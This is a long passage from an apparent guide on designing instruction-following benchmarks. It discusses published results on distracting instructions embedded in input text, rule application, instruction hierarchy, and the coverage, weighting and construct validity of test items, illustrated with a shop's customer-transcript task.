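The simplest way to test the first case is to make the whole input a request. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*. Their benchmark, DIM-Bench, pairs each of four instruction tasks (rewriting, proofreading, translation and style transfer) with each of five kinds of input (reasoning questions, requests for code, mathematics problems, questions that test for social bias, and story summaries followed by a question). Each of the 20 combinations has 100 examples. A model might have to translate a mathematics problem into Portuguese without solving it, or proofread a request for code without writing any. The prompt labels the two parts "Instruction:" and "Input:", so the intended behaviour is clear.

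GPT-4o judged the answers using two or three yes/no questions per combination, and an answer passed only if it got the right verdict on all of them. When the model had to translate a multiple-choice question into French, for example, GPT-4o checked whether the result was in French, whether it was still a multiple-choice question, and whether any options were missing.

None of the six models that Hwang and colleagues tested was reliable, and they had by far the most trouble with story summaries that ended in a question. Averaged over models and instructions, accuracy was 0.051 on these summaries, compared with 0.612 on requests for code and 0.738 on mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o both scored 0.00 when they had to rewrite the summary. The researchers judged that most failures on the summaries were attempts to answer the question.

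A faulty judge could also produce a score of zero, so the researchers compared the lengths of the inputs and outputs. A rewritten or translated passage should be roughly as long as the original. The inputs averaged between 744 and 905 tokens, depending on the instruction, but most of the outputs had fewer than 200. A long output could still be wrong, but outputs this short confirm that the models were not rewriting the passages.

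Longer inputs also seem to make the distraction worse. On translation, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 0.28 on story inputs averaging 362 tokens to 0.05 on those averaging 3,007, and GPT-4o's fell from 0.31 to 0.02. Hwang and colleagues suggest the reason is that a longer passage puts more distance between the instruction and the question.

Telling Llama-3.1-70B to treat any embedded question as text helped only a little. Its accuracy on translating reasoning questions rose from 0.70 to 0.75, and on story inputs it reached only 0.13. Moving the instruction from before the input to after it had a much larger effect in one case, lowering accuracy on translating requests for code from 0.82 to 0.08.

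### Stray remarks in ordinary documents

The shop's transcript is an ordinary text with a stray line in it, not a request in itself. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DistractionIF, a benchmark for this situation. The model has one main task, such as translating a text, polishing it or extracting names and dates. Each text contains three harmless distractors, drawn from more than 40 types and worded like leftover office notes, such as a colleague's comment that the key points should be a numbered list or a reminder that lines must be short enough for a phone.

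Gemini 3 Pro wrote the texts, along with a reference answer and five criteria for each. An answer must carry out the main task, ignore the three distractors (one criterion for each), and have the right format. It must meet all five criteria. The researchers checked every set of criteria by hand and corrected about 2% of them.

They also varied whether the main instruction appears in the same message as the text, in a later message, or in the system prompt. The system prompt holds the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user writes anything.

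The best-known result concerns Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba. With reasoning switched off, the model with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) had an average pass rate of 65.97% over the three placements, compared with 37.6% for the model with 235 billion. The larger model did worse in every placement, although models with more parameters usually do better on benchmarks.

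Letting the models reason before answering lowered the scores of Qwen3's dense models, which have up to about 32 billion parameters and use all of them for every token. It raised the scores of all three mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The smallest of these has 30 billion parameters in total, about as many as the largest dense model, so total size alone can't explain the difference. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the design from that of scale, because they lacked dense models as large as the biggest mixture-of-experts ones.

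Some of the criteria may not show whether a model followed an instruction in the input text. In one example, the user asks for the names, places, times and events in an incident report but doesn't specify a format, and a manager quoted in the report asks for a numbered list. A model could use a numbered list without following the manager's request. In another example, the user asks which of four categories a chat log belongs to, and a distractor forbids mathematical formulas. The right answer, "Code Refactoring", contains no formula whether or not the distractor affected the model.

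### Size, or a lenient judge?

Bigger models may be more distractible, but the result could also come from a judge that is too lenient with weak models. A very small model may lack the ability to follow a remark buried in a document, and would then meet the three distractor criteria by default. Its score would depend on the main task and the format, and it would pass if the judge, again GPT-4o, counted a clumsy translation as completing the task.

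The judge's instructions do not rule this out. They describe GPT-4o as an auditor of robustness and list the distractors to look for, but do not include the reference answer. In one example where the model must continue a story, the criterion for the main task is only whether it "correctly complete[d] the main task (Completion)". Su and colleagues checked 200 of GPT-4o's judgements for each of a selection of models and describe disagreements as rare. But they give no agreement rate, do not name the models in the check, and do not report scores on each of the five criteria by model size.

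However, leniency would have to be extreme to explain the whole drop. The gap is 65.97 − 37.6 = 28.4 points. If the largest model's marks are right, 43% of the smallest model's passes (28.4 / 65.97) would have to be mistakes. Among 200 of its answers, about 132 would be passes, and about 57 of those would be wrong. Anyone who checked that sample by hand would have noticed, provided that the check included the smallest model.

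Su and colleagues also offer evidence that does not depend on how GPT-4o marked the small models. They measured the perplexity of failed answers by Qwen3-235B and of correct reference answers under six dense Qwen3 models. Perplexity is lower when a model assigns a text a higher probability. Under the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the failed answers had 2.24 times the perplexity of the correct ones. Under the 32-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 1.30, so the larger model separated the two less sharply.

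This is weak evidence for an effect of size. The failed answers came from the largest model in the same family, and the bigger models may assign them high probability partly because their own writing style is similar. The ratio also predicts behaviour only loosely. When the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter model to resist distractors, its pass rate with the instruction and text in one message rose from 54% to 66%, but its ratio rose only from 1.45 to 1.51.

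Larger models did not consistently do better on DIM-Bench either. Llama-3.1-70B beat the 8-billion-parameter Llama in 17 of the 20 combinations, and both scored zero in the other three. But GPT-4o-mini, which is cheaper than GPT-4o and presumably smaller, beat GPT-4o in 16.

Larger Qwen3 models without reasoning probably do act on stray remarks more often than smaller ones, though by how much is uncertain, and this is probably not a general effect of model size. Style may also contribute to the difference: if larger models use numbered lists and headings more readily, they will fail some distractor criteria without having followed the stray remarks.

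Two additions would settle most of this. The researchers could publish the pass rate for each criterion at each size, and have people re-mark the main task without knowing which model wrote each answer. They could also run every task on a copy of the text without the distractors. If a model produces a numbered list for 20% of the clean texts and 50% of the texts that contain the manager's remark, the remark accounts for 30 percentage points and the model's habits for the other 20. For the shop, they could use a second transcript without the line about Spanish.

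### Rules the model has been told to apply

A model that ignored every instruction in its input text would do perfectly on tests where those instructions are distractors, but it would fail when a user supplied a policy to follow. Following a policy requires the model to find the rules that apply, notice exceptions, and ignore the rest.

*RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a refund policy to illustrate the difficulty. Items are refundable within seven days, opened items are not refundable, and defective items are refundable even if opened. The customer, Dana Reed, has presumably opened the box, since she knows the kettle is broken. A model that stopped at the second rule would refuse the refund, although the third rule allows it.

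The benchmark has 96 questions about invented situations. For each question, the model sees a list of 200 rules and must pick out the five it needs. The rules started as simple if-then statements from government reports, how-to guides, contracts and book summaries, and a language model then added conditions, exceptions, conflicts and priorities. Three scores distinguish different kinds of failure. Rule recall is the share of the needed rules that the model cites. Rule precision is the share of its cited rules that it applies correctly. The rubric score, out of 100, rates the whole answer, including its reasoning. If a model cites four rules, three of which are among the five needed, and applies two correctly, its recall is 3/5 = 60% and its precision is 2/4 = 50%.

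Yu and colleagues tested 11 models, with reasoning switched off where possible. GPT-5.5 had the highest rubric score (53.83) when all five rules came from one type of source, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest (50.27) when they came from several. Kimi K2.6 had the highest recall in the single-source setting (72.92%) but a rubric score of only 32.50, so citing the right rules did not guarantee a good answer. Models had the most difficulty with rules containing exceptions, which they applied correctly 34.6% of the time, compared with 42.7% for rules containing conflicts.

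Irrelevant rules made the task harder. MiniMax M2.7 scored 40.5 on the rubric when given only the rules it needed and 25.4 when given 200 rules. But 40.5 is already poor, so most of its difficulty came from applying the rules. Across all models, 65.6% of the answers that cited every needed rule still misapplied at least one. Scores also fell as the number of dependent steps grew, from an average of 68.1 for chains of two steps to 31.2 for four. Only 96 questions are spread over these lengths, so the exact averages are less reliable than the downward trend.

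*CL-bench* is larger and less uniform. Its 500 contexts include product manuals, invented legal systems and new programming languages, and experts wrote or altered the material so that models could not have learned it in training. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets every criterion, and each task has 16.6 criteria on average. In a trial without the context, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With the context, ten models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

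Models did much better with some kinds of rules than others. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks on laws and regulations, but most solved fewer than 15% of those on new mathematical systems. Zhong and colleagues also found differences between types of criteria. GPT-5.1 met 80.1% of the criteria that forbade something, 68.4% of those about order, and 65.9% of those about completeness.

In one *CL-bench* task, a user's request conflicts with the rules. The input contains the manual for a fleet of delivery drones, and the user demands an urgent delivery with a command that isn't in the manual. The system prompt instructs the model to refuse unsafe requests and offer an alternative that uses only documented commands. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused the command, but its alternative left out the manual's compulsory airspace request, the drone's number and the destination, so it met two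 of the four criteria.

### Checking the expected answer against the rules

Rules in the input also create a risk for benchmark builders, because the expected answer may break them. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine benchmarks in which models apply written policies to cases. In one, a tax form has a line that the taxpayer must set to zero if the result is negative, but the program that produced the reference answers omitted this step. In one case, the program calculated a refund of $387 where the form's rules give a tax bill of $703, so the benchmark marked the correct answer wrong. Restoring the step changed 27 of the 300 reference answers.

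A benchmark can also omit a rule by accident. Xiao and Cai found a legal question whose supporting excerpt left out the table of tax rates needed to answer it. A model may therefore have answered correctly because it learned the rates in training, or incorrectly even though it can apply rules it is given.

The remedy is to trace every part of the expected answer back to a sentence in the input. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a strict version of this check for conversational agents. A judge model flags any action in the expected behaviour as invented unless the policy states it or a required step necessarily implies it. If the shop's policy covered only refunds, a reference answer that also offered Dana Reed a voucher would fail.

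### When instructions conflict or the intent is unclear

Ranking the sources of instructions can settle some doubtful cases in advance. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) ranks system messages first, followed by user messages, earlier conversation and the output of tools such as web search. In one task, the system message tells the model to extract the verbs from the user's text, and the user's message asks for a Spanish translation. The correct answer is the list of verbs, because the system message ranks higher.

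Each of the nine tasks in *IHEval* comes in three settings: everything in a single message, instructions divided between sources that agree, and instructions divided between sources that conflict. GPT-4o averaged 91.9, 91.0 and 70.0 in these settings, and Llama-3.1-70B averaged 92.3, 78.8 and 14.0. Llama's drop to 78.8 occurred without any conflict, and anyone testing only the conflict setting would have mistaken it for a failure to respect the ranking of sources.

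Zhang and colleagues designed their scoring to discourage models from asking for clarification, because in their view a model that asks is treating both instructions as equal. That is fair when the instructions are ranked, but it would be unfair to a model given only the instruction "Draft a reply to the customer" and a transcript with a line about Spanish, because the ranking doesn't establish whether the shop has adopted the customer's preference.

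Whether a model should follow an instruction can depend more on who wrote it, and to whom, than on where it appears. When DistractionIF places the input text in an earlier message, it instructs the judge to disregard statements in the conversation history, such as a reminder to always answer in English, unless the user repeats them. This is right for a remark inside a pasted document, but if the user had written the reminder as a standing preference, most people would expect the model to remember it.

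Without a clear rule, a benchmark can give identical inputs different labels. Xiao and Cai looked for such cases in PolicyGuardBench, where models decide whether a record of actions violates a policy. They found 60 groups of identical inputs with conflicting labels in the stricter version's test set of 11,545 records. A model that always gives the same answer to the same input must get at least one record in each group wrong. For example, if three identical records are labeled "violation", "violation" and "no violation", it can match at most two. Across all 60 groups, such a model must disagree with at least 61 labels, however good it is.

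They found a similar clash in ShARC, a benchmark where models either answer a question from a rule or ask for more information. Two records look the same to the model, but one has the reference answer "No" and the other has a request for clarification. The records differ only in an annotation that the model never sees.

The simplest way to fix an ambiguous task is to rewrite its description until only one reading remains, for example by adding "in English" to the shop's request. If the ambiguity is worth testing, the criteria can accept every reasonable reading or require the model to ask the user a question, but a required question means the task needs a way for the model to ask it and receive a reply. Hwang and colleagues were more cautious and left summarisation out of DIM-Bench, because users may want different summaries of the same question and a judge would struggle to say which followed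 the instruction.

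## Choosing what the test covers, and what coverage means for validity

Hwang and colleagues left summarisation out of DIM-Bench, which made its verdicts easier to trust. But it also means the benchmark can't show whether a model obeys a stray instruction while summarising, which is what the shop needs to know. Everyone who builds a benchmark makes similar choices. A benchmark's coverage is the kinds of criteria, tasks and settings it includes, and the number of each, and it limits what anyone can conclude from the score.

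### Construct and content validity

A construct is the ability that a tester wants to measure. Testers can't measure instruction following directly, as they can temperature, so they have to infer it from performance on particular items. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) points out that psychologists have the same problem with intelligence and depression. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports a claim about the construct. Content validity, one part of construct validity, is how well the test's contents represent the important parts of the construct.

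A test can fail by leaving out part of what it is meant to measure. Alaa and colleagues cite a 1982 comparison of the Beck Depression Inventory, a widely used questionnaire, with the nine official criteria for depression at the time. The questionnaire covered six criteria well, covered changes in sleep and eating only partly, and omitted agitation. A benchmark for complex instructions has a similar gap if none of its tasks forbid anything, because a model that ignores prohibitions could still get full marks.

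Scores can also depend on something outside the construct, which psychologists call construct-irrelevant variance. *Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment* (2025) gives extraneous items as one cause. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, seems to have this problem. In one question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found that model rankings on BBQ's accuracy score resemble rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than rankings on other bias benchmarks.

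What counts as outside the construct depends on what the test is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks in their review require a specific output format, and they warn that this can hide the ability under test. A misplaced bracket is irrelevant to a test of reasoning but is a real failure in a test of complex instructions. In the latter, specialist knowledge is outside the construct. For example, a model asked for five numbered points on inheritance tax may fail because it knows little about tax.

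According to *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), a large and representative set of items is not enough for content validity. The builder also has to justify the choice of tasks and items and the definition of an error. This justification matters even more when a language model writes the items. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) warns that generated items may miss the construct or introduce extraneous factors, and that researchers rarely check for these problems.

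### Drawing up a coverage table

Gaps in coverage are easiest to find before anyone has written a task, so the builder starts with the claim that the score should support. For the shop, that claim might be "The model follows our staff's instructions about customer transcripts, in English and Spanish, including requests to revise an answer." The test then needs tasks for each part of the claim, including some in Spanish and some with more than one turn, so that it covers requests for revision.

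A plan for 300 tasks with 1,500 criteria might look like this.

| Dimension | Planned coverage |
|---|---|
| Criterion type | Required content 600, layout 250, length 200, forbidden content 200, no invented facts 150, right language 100 |
| Where the requirement is stated | Task description 1,050, style note in the input 200, neither 250 |
| Task | Summarise 120, draft a reply 100, extract details into a table 80 |
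| Criteria per task | Three, five or seven, with 100 tasks each |
| Language | English 200, Spanish 100 |
| Turns | Single request 200, request and follow-up 100 |

The first two rows count criteria and the others count tasks. The shop's original request is a single-turn summary task in English with seven criteria, including the unstated one about invented facts. It adds two to the count for required content (the order number and the refund) and one to the count for each of the other types.

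These totals can be misleading even when they look adequate. If all 100 Spanish tasks were table extractions, a low score in Spanish might only show that the model is bad at making tables. The builder also has to look at combinations, but the table has 648 of them (6 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2), so 1,500 criteria would average about two per combination. It is more practical to fill only the combinations that the claim needs. If the shop wants to say that a model keeps to word limits in both languages, it needs plenty of length criteria in each language, spread over the same tasks.

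The number of criteria per task needs particular care, because tasks with more criteria tend to differ in other ways too. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) therefore keeps the task description the same and varies the number of added requirements, with a balanced number of samples at each level. This makes it easier to attribute a fall in the score to the number of requirements. How the requirements combine also matters, and another benchmark, ComplexBench, focuses on this.

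### Naming a category is not the same as testing it

A builder can truthfully list a category as covered even if it contains only one item. CELLO's published table of sample counts shows how this happens. It lists how many samples test each of the four criteria, and most samples test more than one.

| Task | Samples | Format | Task phrases | Input | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 49 | 49 | 35 | 49 | 0 |
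| Planning | 52 | 52 | 46 | 48 | 0 |
| Specialists' prompts | 20 | 20 | 15 | 6 | 2 |
| Brainstorming, one turn | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 15 |
| Writing, one turn | 23 | 2 | 23 | 2 | 12 |
| Keywords | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Question answering | 89 | 0 | 0 | 89 | 0 |
| Summarising | 108 | 0 | 0 | 108 | 0 |
| Structured data | 38 | 6 | 0 | 38 | 0 |
| Brainstorming, several turns | 52 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 36 |
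| Writing, several turns | 57 | 3 | 35 | 48 | 43 |
| All | 523 | 217 | 239 | 414 | 108 |

CELLO covers summarising, formats and length limits, but not in the combination the shop needs. None of its 108 summarising samples has a format or count criterion, and all but two of the samples with a count limit are writing or brainstorming tasks. A model could therefore do very well on CELLO and still be unable to summarise a transcript in three numbered points under 80 words.

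The table also shows that many of the instructions are complex only in their input. All the summarising and question-answering samples have just one of the four criteria, as do 32 of the structured-data samples. That makes at least 229 of the 523 samples, or 44%.

A small cell gives an imprecise result even when the items are good. If a model passes a share *p* of *n* independent items, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the usual 95% margin is about twice that. For a model that passes 70%, the margin is about 20 percentage points with 20 items, 9 with 100 and 4.5 with 400. With one item, the only possible results are 0 and 100%. The true margins are often wider because criteria in the same task are not independent. For example, a model that misreads the transcript may get both the refund and the order number wrong.

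*CFBench* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to an earlier benchmark, FollowBench, which has only 75 tasks that mix types of constraint. At a pass rate of 70%, 75 tasks give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The smallest of CFBench's ten main categories contains 160 constraints, which gives a margin of about 7 points at the same pass rate.

### Coverage sets the weights

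Even when every part of the test has enough items, the builder has to combine the results, and the mix of items affects which model scores higher. The models that He and colleagues tested on CELLO included two Chinese chat models, Qwen and Baichuan-chat. Qwen has the higher published average, 0.642 to 0.637. That average weights the tasks equally within each of CELLO's two groups, then weights the groups equally. The other rows below apply different weights to the paper's own scores by task and by criterion.

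| What counts equally | Qwen | Baichuan-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks within each group, then the two groups (published) | 0.642 | 0.637 |
| All 523 samples | 0.679 | 0.661 |
| The four criteria | 0.636 | 0.650 |
| Every use of a criterion in a sample (978 in all) | 0.632 | 0.638 |

The models' answers are the same in every row. Baichuan-chat is much better at count limits (0.662 to 0.570) and slightly better on the input criterion, while Qwen is better on task phrases and slightly better on format. If the other three criteria share the weight not given to the count limit, Qwen leads when the count limit's weight is below about 11%, and Baichuan-chat leads when it is higher.

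The published average also gives individual samples very unequal influence, because He and colleagues averaged by task and the number of samples varies between tasks. Summarising and keyword extraction, both in the complex-input group, each make up a twelfth of the total. But there are 108 summarising samples and 15 keyword samples, so one keyword sample counts as much as 7.2 summarising samples. He and colleagues probably did not intend this.

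None of the four rows is the correct one, and gaps this small could be due to chance. The figure 0.642 measures performance on one particular mixture, but a reader who sees only that number will take it as a measure of complex instruction following in general. A business that mostly cares about length limits would want a different mixture and, on these figures, might choose a different model.

### Where the categories come from

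One way to find categories for a test is to collect requests and see what people ask for. For CFBench, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues gathered instructions from online logs and standard language-processing tasks, then used length filters and clustering to select 30,000. They used language models to extract more than 5,000 distinct constraints from these instructions. Experts removed the constraints that made no sense and sorted the rest into ten categories: content, numbers, style, format, language, situation, examples, prohibitions, contradictions and rules. The benchmark has 1,000 Chinese tasks from 20 areas of life.

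The alternative is to start from what a program can check. IFEval, a 2023 benchmark, uses 25 kinds of requirement chosen this way, and the CFBench researchers place them in only four of the ten categories. Nobody has to argue about the verdicts. But a builder who kept only the requirements a program can check easily would have to drop the shop's refund criterion, because an answer can word the refund decision in many ways.

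Starting from logs can also reveal categories that test builders might never think of. CFBench includes contradictory constraints, such as a request to cover every detail of a transcript in ten words, because the researchers found them common in online logs and easy to overlook. Many of the models they tested did badly on these.

CFBench's mix of constraints was meant as a compromise between the distribution in real requests and an even one. Content constraints make up about a third of the total and outnumber rule constraints by almost nine to one. The average score therefore neither estimates how often a typical user would be satisfied nor weights the categories equally. The gap between the benchmark's easy and hard halves is also difficult to interpret. GPT-4o met every constraint in 86.8% of the easy tasks and 43.8% of the hard ones. The hard tasks have more constraints (4.89 on average,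 compared with 3.59), but their instructions are also nearly 50% longer, so the number of constraints may not explain the whole drop.

A builder can check coverage by sorting the benchmark's tasks and a sample of real work into the same categories. Alaa and colleagues sorted questions from MedQA, a benchmark drawn from medical licensing exams, and doctors' notes from a large hospital into 15 kinds of clinical situation. They found that MedQA had too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment. The notes also contained far more medical concepts, many of them irrelevant to the decision being made. The shop could do the same with a few hundred logged requests. If 40% of the requests are for a draft reply but only 10% of the test tasks are, the plan needs changing.

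### What happens when the instructions go against habit

Logs contain few unusual requests, so tests built from them also have gaps in coverage. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) built the *Inverse IFEval* benchmark entirely from instructions that conflict with what models learn in training. They listed the conventions that annotators follow when they write example answers for models, such as giving correct facts, adding comments to code and using a readable layout, and then reversed them. The eight resulting types of instruction include requests for code without comments, deliberately wrong answers, and advice with no bullet points or paragraph breaks. The benchmark has 1,012 questions, half in Chinese and half in English.

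The researchers compared the rankings of 15 models on IFEval and Inverse IFEval. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first and second on both. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 rose from 12th on IFEval to 6th on Inverse IFEval, while OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B dropped from 4th to 9th. Two versions of Qwen3-235B reversed order. On IFEval, the non-reasoning version ranked 5th and the reasoning version 10th. On Inverse IFEval, the reasoning version ranked 8th, and the non-reasoning version ranked 13th according to the paper's chart or 15th according to its text.

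Scores also vary widely across the eight types. On the English questions, the Qwen version without reasoning scored 85.37 for leaving comments out of code but 21.86 for giving deliberately wrong answers. Its published overall score is 40.28, whereas an equal average of the eight types would give 44.7 and weighting them by number of questions would give 47.6. The published figure must use some other weighting, and a reader can't tell what it represents.

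The language of the questions makes as much difference as the type of instruction. The Chinese and English questions are translations of each other, yet GPT-OSS-120B beat the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B by 10.4 points in English and lost to it by 10.7 in Chinese. A test builder who used only one language and didn't say which would be presenting one of these results as general.

Whether a test of complex instructions should include such items depends on the claim being made. The researchers compare the instructions to the puzzles in an IQ test, which nobody meets in daily life but which may still measure something general. They don't claim that the instructions are useful in practice. This is a reasonable defence if the claim is about flexibility. The shop's test should include requests for replies without bullet points, because the shop will sometimes want them, but a model shouldn't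 lose marks for being bad at giving deliberately wrong answers, which the shop will never want.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Gaps like CELLO's are common. Bean and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 articles from six leading conferences for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", and found 2,189 matches. A small language model narrowed these to 522, from which 29 experts chose 445 and answered 21 questions about each. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the articles, and their agreement beyond chance was moderate, at 0.524.

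Of the articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. In 61.2% of cases, the ability had several components. Sampling was often weak, with 12.3% of the benchmarks using only conveniently available data and 17.1% using random sampling for at least some items. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% reported statistical tests or margins of uncertainty when comparing models, and just 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what its builders said it did.

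The researchers use AIME as an example of how convenient data can distort a result. Students take this mathematics exam without a calculator, so its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that reuses AIME questions would not predict how well models handle large numbers, which are harder for them.

They make eight recommendations. Builders should define the ability and say what they have left out, keep unrelated skills from affecting the score, and choose items that represent the range of tasks. They should state the limits of any data they reuse and prepare for the possibility that models saw the items in training. They should also report sample sizes and uncertainty, study models' errors, and justify the claim that the test measures the ability. A coverage table helps most with the first three, and it makes the last easier because readers can compare that claim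 with the table's counts.

The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference, and its automatic screening may have dropped some relevant articles.

### Do the scores agree where they should?

A coverage table shows what the items look like, but not whether they measure the same thing. To check that, a builder can compare scores across many models, looking for convergent evidence, which is agreement between tests of the same construct, and discriminant evidence, which is weaker agreement between tests of different constructs. Kearns (2025) explains why both are necessary in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. If two mathematics benchmarks rank models similarly, they may both measure mathematical ability. But if they agree equally well with a geography test, there is no reason to call what they share "mathematical".

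Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 sets of multiple-choice puzzles. The average correlation between two sets was 0.64, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. Much of this correlation came from model size, because bigger models tend to do better on everything. After Kearns removed the effect of size, the average fell to 0.48. The raw correlation was 0.93 between two similar puzzles about looking up facts in a list, and 0.11 between a puzzle about sport and one about liars.

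In an ordinary statistical model of these scores, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the puzzles shared, and it seemed to be a stand-in for size. Kearns proposed a model that accounts for size separately and assumes that scores rise along an S-shaped curve. In this model, two factors accounted for 41% and 36% of the variation. The curve seems to explain most of the change, because a version with the curve but without size gave almost the same split. Kearns's model also predicted scores on unseen puzzles somewhat better than an existing method, but the difference was not statistically significant.

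Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on a much wider range of tests, 56 benchmarks in all, and kept 48 of them for the main analysis. Reasoning benchmarks agreed about as well with knowledge benchmarks as with one another, so the two labels may not refer to separate abilities. Bias benchmarks often disagreed with one another, as did benchmarks for refusing harmful requests. The researchers don't take this as proof that the benchmarks are badly built, since "bias" may cover several unrelated things.

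Their result on scoring is the most relevant to open-ended tasks. They tested whether two benchmarks give more similar rankings when they share a concept or a format (multiple choice, written answers that must match a label, or written answers marked by a judge model). Both helped, but format had about twice the effect, with a coefficient of 0.275 compared with 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between benchmarks with a judge model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and sharing a concept no longer helped.

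This casts some doubt on the comparison between IFEval and Inverse IFEval. A program scores IFEval responses, while judge models score Inverse IFEval responses, so the different scoring methods may explain part of the change in rankings. A test builder could check this by writing counter-intuitive instructions that a program can verify, such as a ban on bullet points, and scoring the same responses with both a program and judge models.

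Psychologists usually separate the two influences by measuring each of several abilities with each of several methods. The shop could have both a program and a judge model check word limits and order numbers for a few dozen models. If the two measures of word limits correlate at 0.8, and the program's scores for word limits and order numbers correlate at 0.4, the scores mostly reflect the ability. If the two correlations are reversed, the scores mostly reflect the method.

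Benchmarks can agree with each other and still all be wrong, so Alaa and colleagues compared MedQA with decisions in real patients' notes. GPT-4 answered 71% of the MedQA questions correctly and Llama 3 answered 54%, but on matching real cases GPT-4 got 28% right and Llama 3 got 48%. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, which makes the reversal hard to interpret, but anyone who chose between the two on their exam scores would have picked the model that did worse on the real cases.

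### The case for a narrow test

A narrow test can be more valid than a broad one if the claim based on it is equally narrow, although the advice so far seems to favour bigger tests with more categories. Suppose the shop writes 300 tasks that check only whether a model keeps to a stated word limit when it summarises an English transcript in one turn. A pass rate of 92% then means that the model kept to the limit in 92% of the tasks, and the shop can act on that. CELLO's score of 0.642 comes from a much broader test, but nobody can say from it what a model with that score will do.

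Bean and colleagues' assessment of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fits this view. They consider it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, despite some faults, and doubt its validity only when people treat the score as evidence of logical reasoning. The items are the same in both cases, but the second claim goes beyond what they cover.

The weakness of narrow tests is that readers overgeneralize from the scores, even when the test's builder carefully limits the claim. People choosing a model want to know how it will handle all their requests, so they apply the score to kinds of instructions the test didn't cover. This can mislead them badly. One Qwen model ranked fifth on IFEval, which uses checkable instructions, but fell at least eight places on Inverse IFEval.

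Broad averages are defensible when there is a reason for the weights. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which adds up five signs of a newborn baby's condition. The signs need not correlate with one another for the total to be useful, because doctors want to know the baby's overall state. The shop could likewise build a composite by weighting each failure according to its consequences. A wrong refund leads to a dispute and a leaked name to a complaint, while a summary of 84 words takes up about two seconds of a supervisor's time.

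## Writing the tasks and their criteria

The shop's coverage plan calls for 300 tasks and 1,500 criteria. To produce them, the builder has to find requests, add constraints, remove contradictions, confirm that each task can be done, write the criteria, and have a second person review the result. An undetected mistake at any of these steps looks like a failure of the model being tested.

### Where the requests come from

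Requests can come from user logs, from experts or from a language model.

| Source | Realism | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| User logs | High, including typing errors and missing information | Cheap to collect, slow to clean | Private data, and too many simple requests |
| Experts | High when they write about their own work | Highest | A small set that reflects the writers' habits |
| Language models | Lowest | Lowest | Uniform wording, and demands nobody would make |

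WildIFEval takes its requests from real users and its criteria from a model, and has about 12,000 tasks. Benchmarks written entirely by people cost more to make, so they are far smaller.

*CCR-Bench* (Xue, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 174 tasks drawn from all three sources. Forty come from the logs of a real medical service. The researchers, who work at China Mobile, anonymised the logs with scripts and manual checks, then favoured requests with several constraints or distracting information. In one task, the model has to turn a ward-round conversation into a note with four headings, adding nothing that the conversation doesn't contain. A person inventing tasks would probably not think of one like this, where the expert's reference answer has "none" under three of the headings.

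### Adding constraints to existing requests

Another 64 of CCR-Bench's tasks come from a pipeline that relies mostly on models. Xue and colleagues started with public collections of chat requests and removed garbled text, long prompts and near-duplicates. They had DeepSeek-V3 separate each request's core task from its constraints, then dropped requests that were incomplete, contradictory, unanswerable or unsafe. DeepSeek-V3 then scored the rest for completeness, clarity and fit with what users want. The researchers sampled from difficult requests that scored above 8 out of 10 and checked the sample by hand, which left 80.

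Gemini 2.5 Pro then added constraints to these 80 requests, much as a model had made CELLO's simple requests harder. The researchers chose types of constraint that are common in practice and that models often break, such as word limits. Experts reviewed and refined the results and kept 64 tasks, each with two to six constraints.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the eight models tested, but the results show no sign that it had an advantage on constraints it had written itself. It met every constraint on 6.4% of these tasks, the lowest rate of the eight, and kept to 5.8% of the word limits.

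Adding constraints can also create contradictions. If a model added "quote everything the agent said" to the shop's task, the summary could not stay under 80 words. Xue and colleagues filtered out contradictions before Gemini added anything, so the experts had to catch any new ones. Builders who want contradictory tasks, as CFBench's did, should label them and write criteria for how the model handles the conflict.

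Completing a task is the surest way to confirm that it can be done. Experts wrote out the correct sequence of actions for CCR-Bench's workflow tasks, such as booking a flight, and a program computed the solutions to puzzles such as mazes. The shop's task can also be done, because the 21-word reference summary used earlier to illustrate word overlap meets all six original criteria.

### Prompts and rubrics written by people

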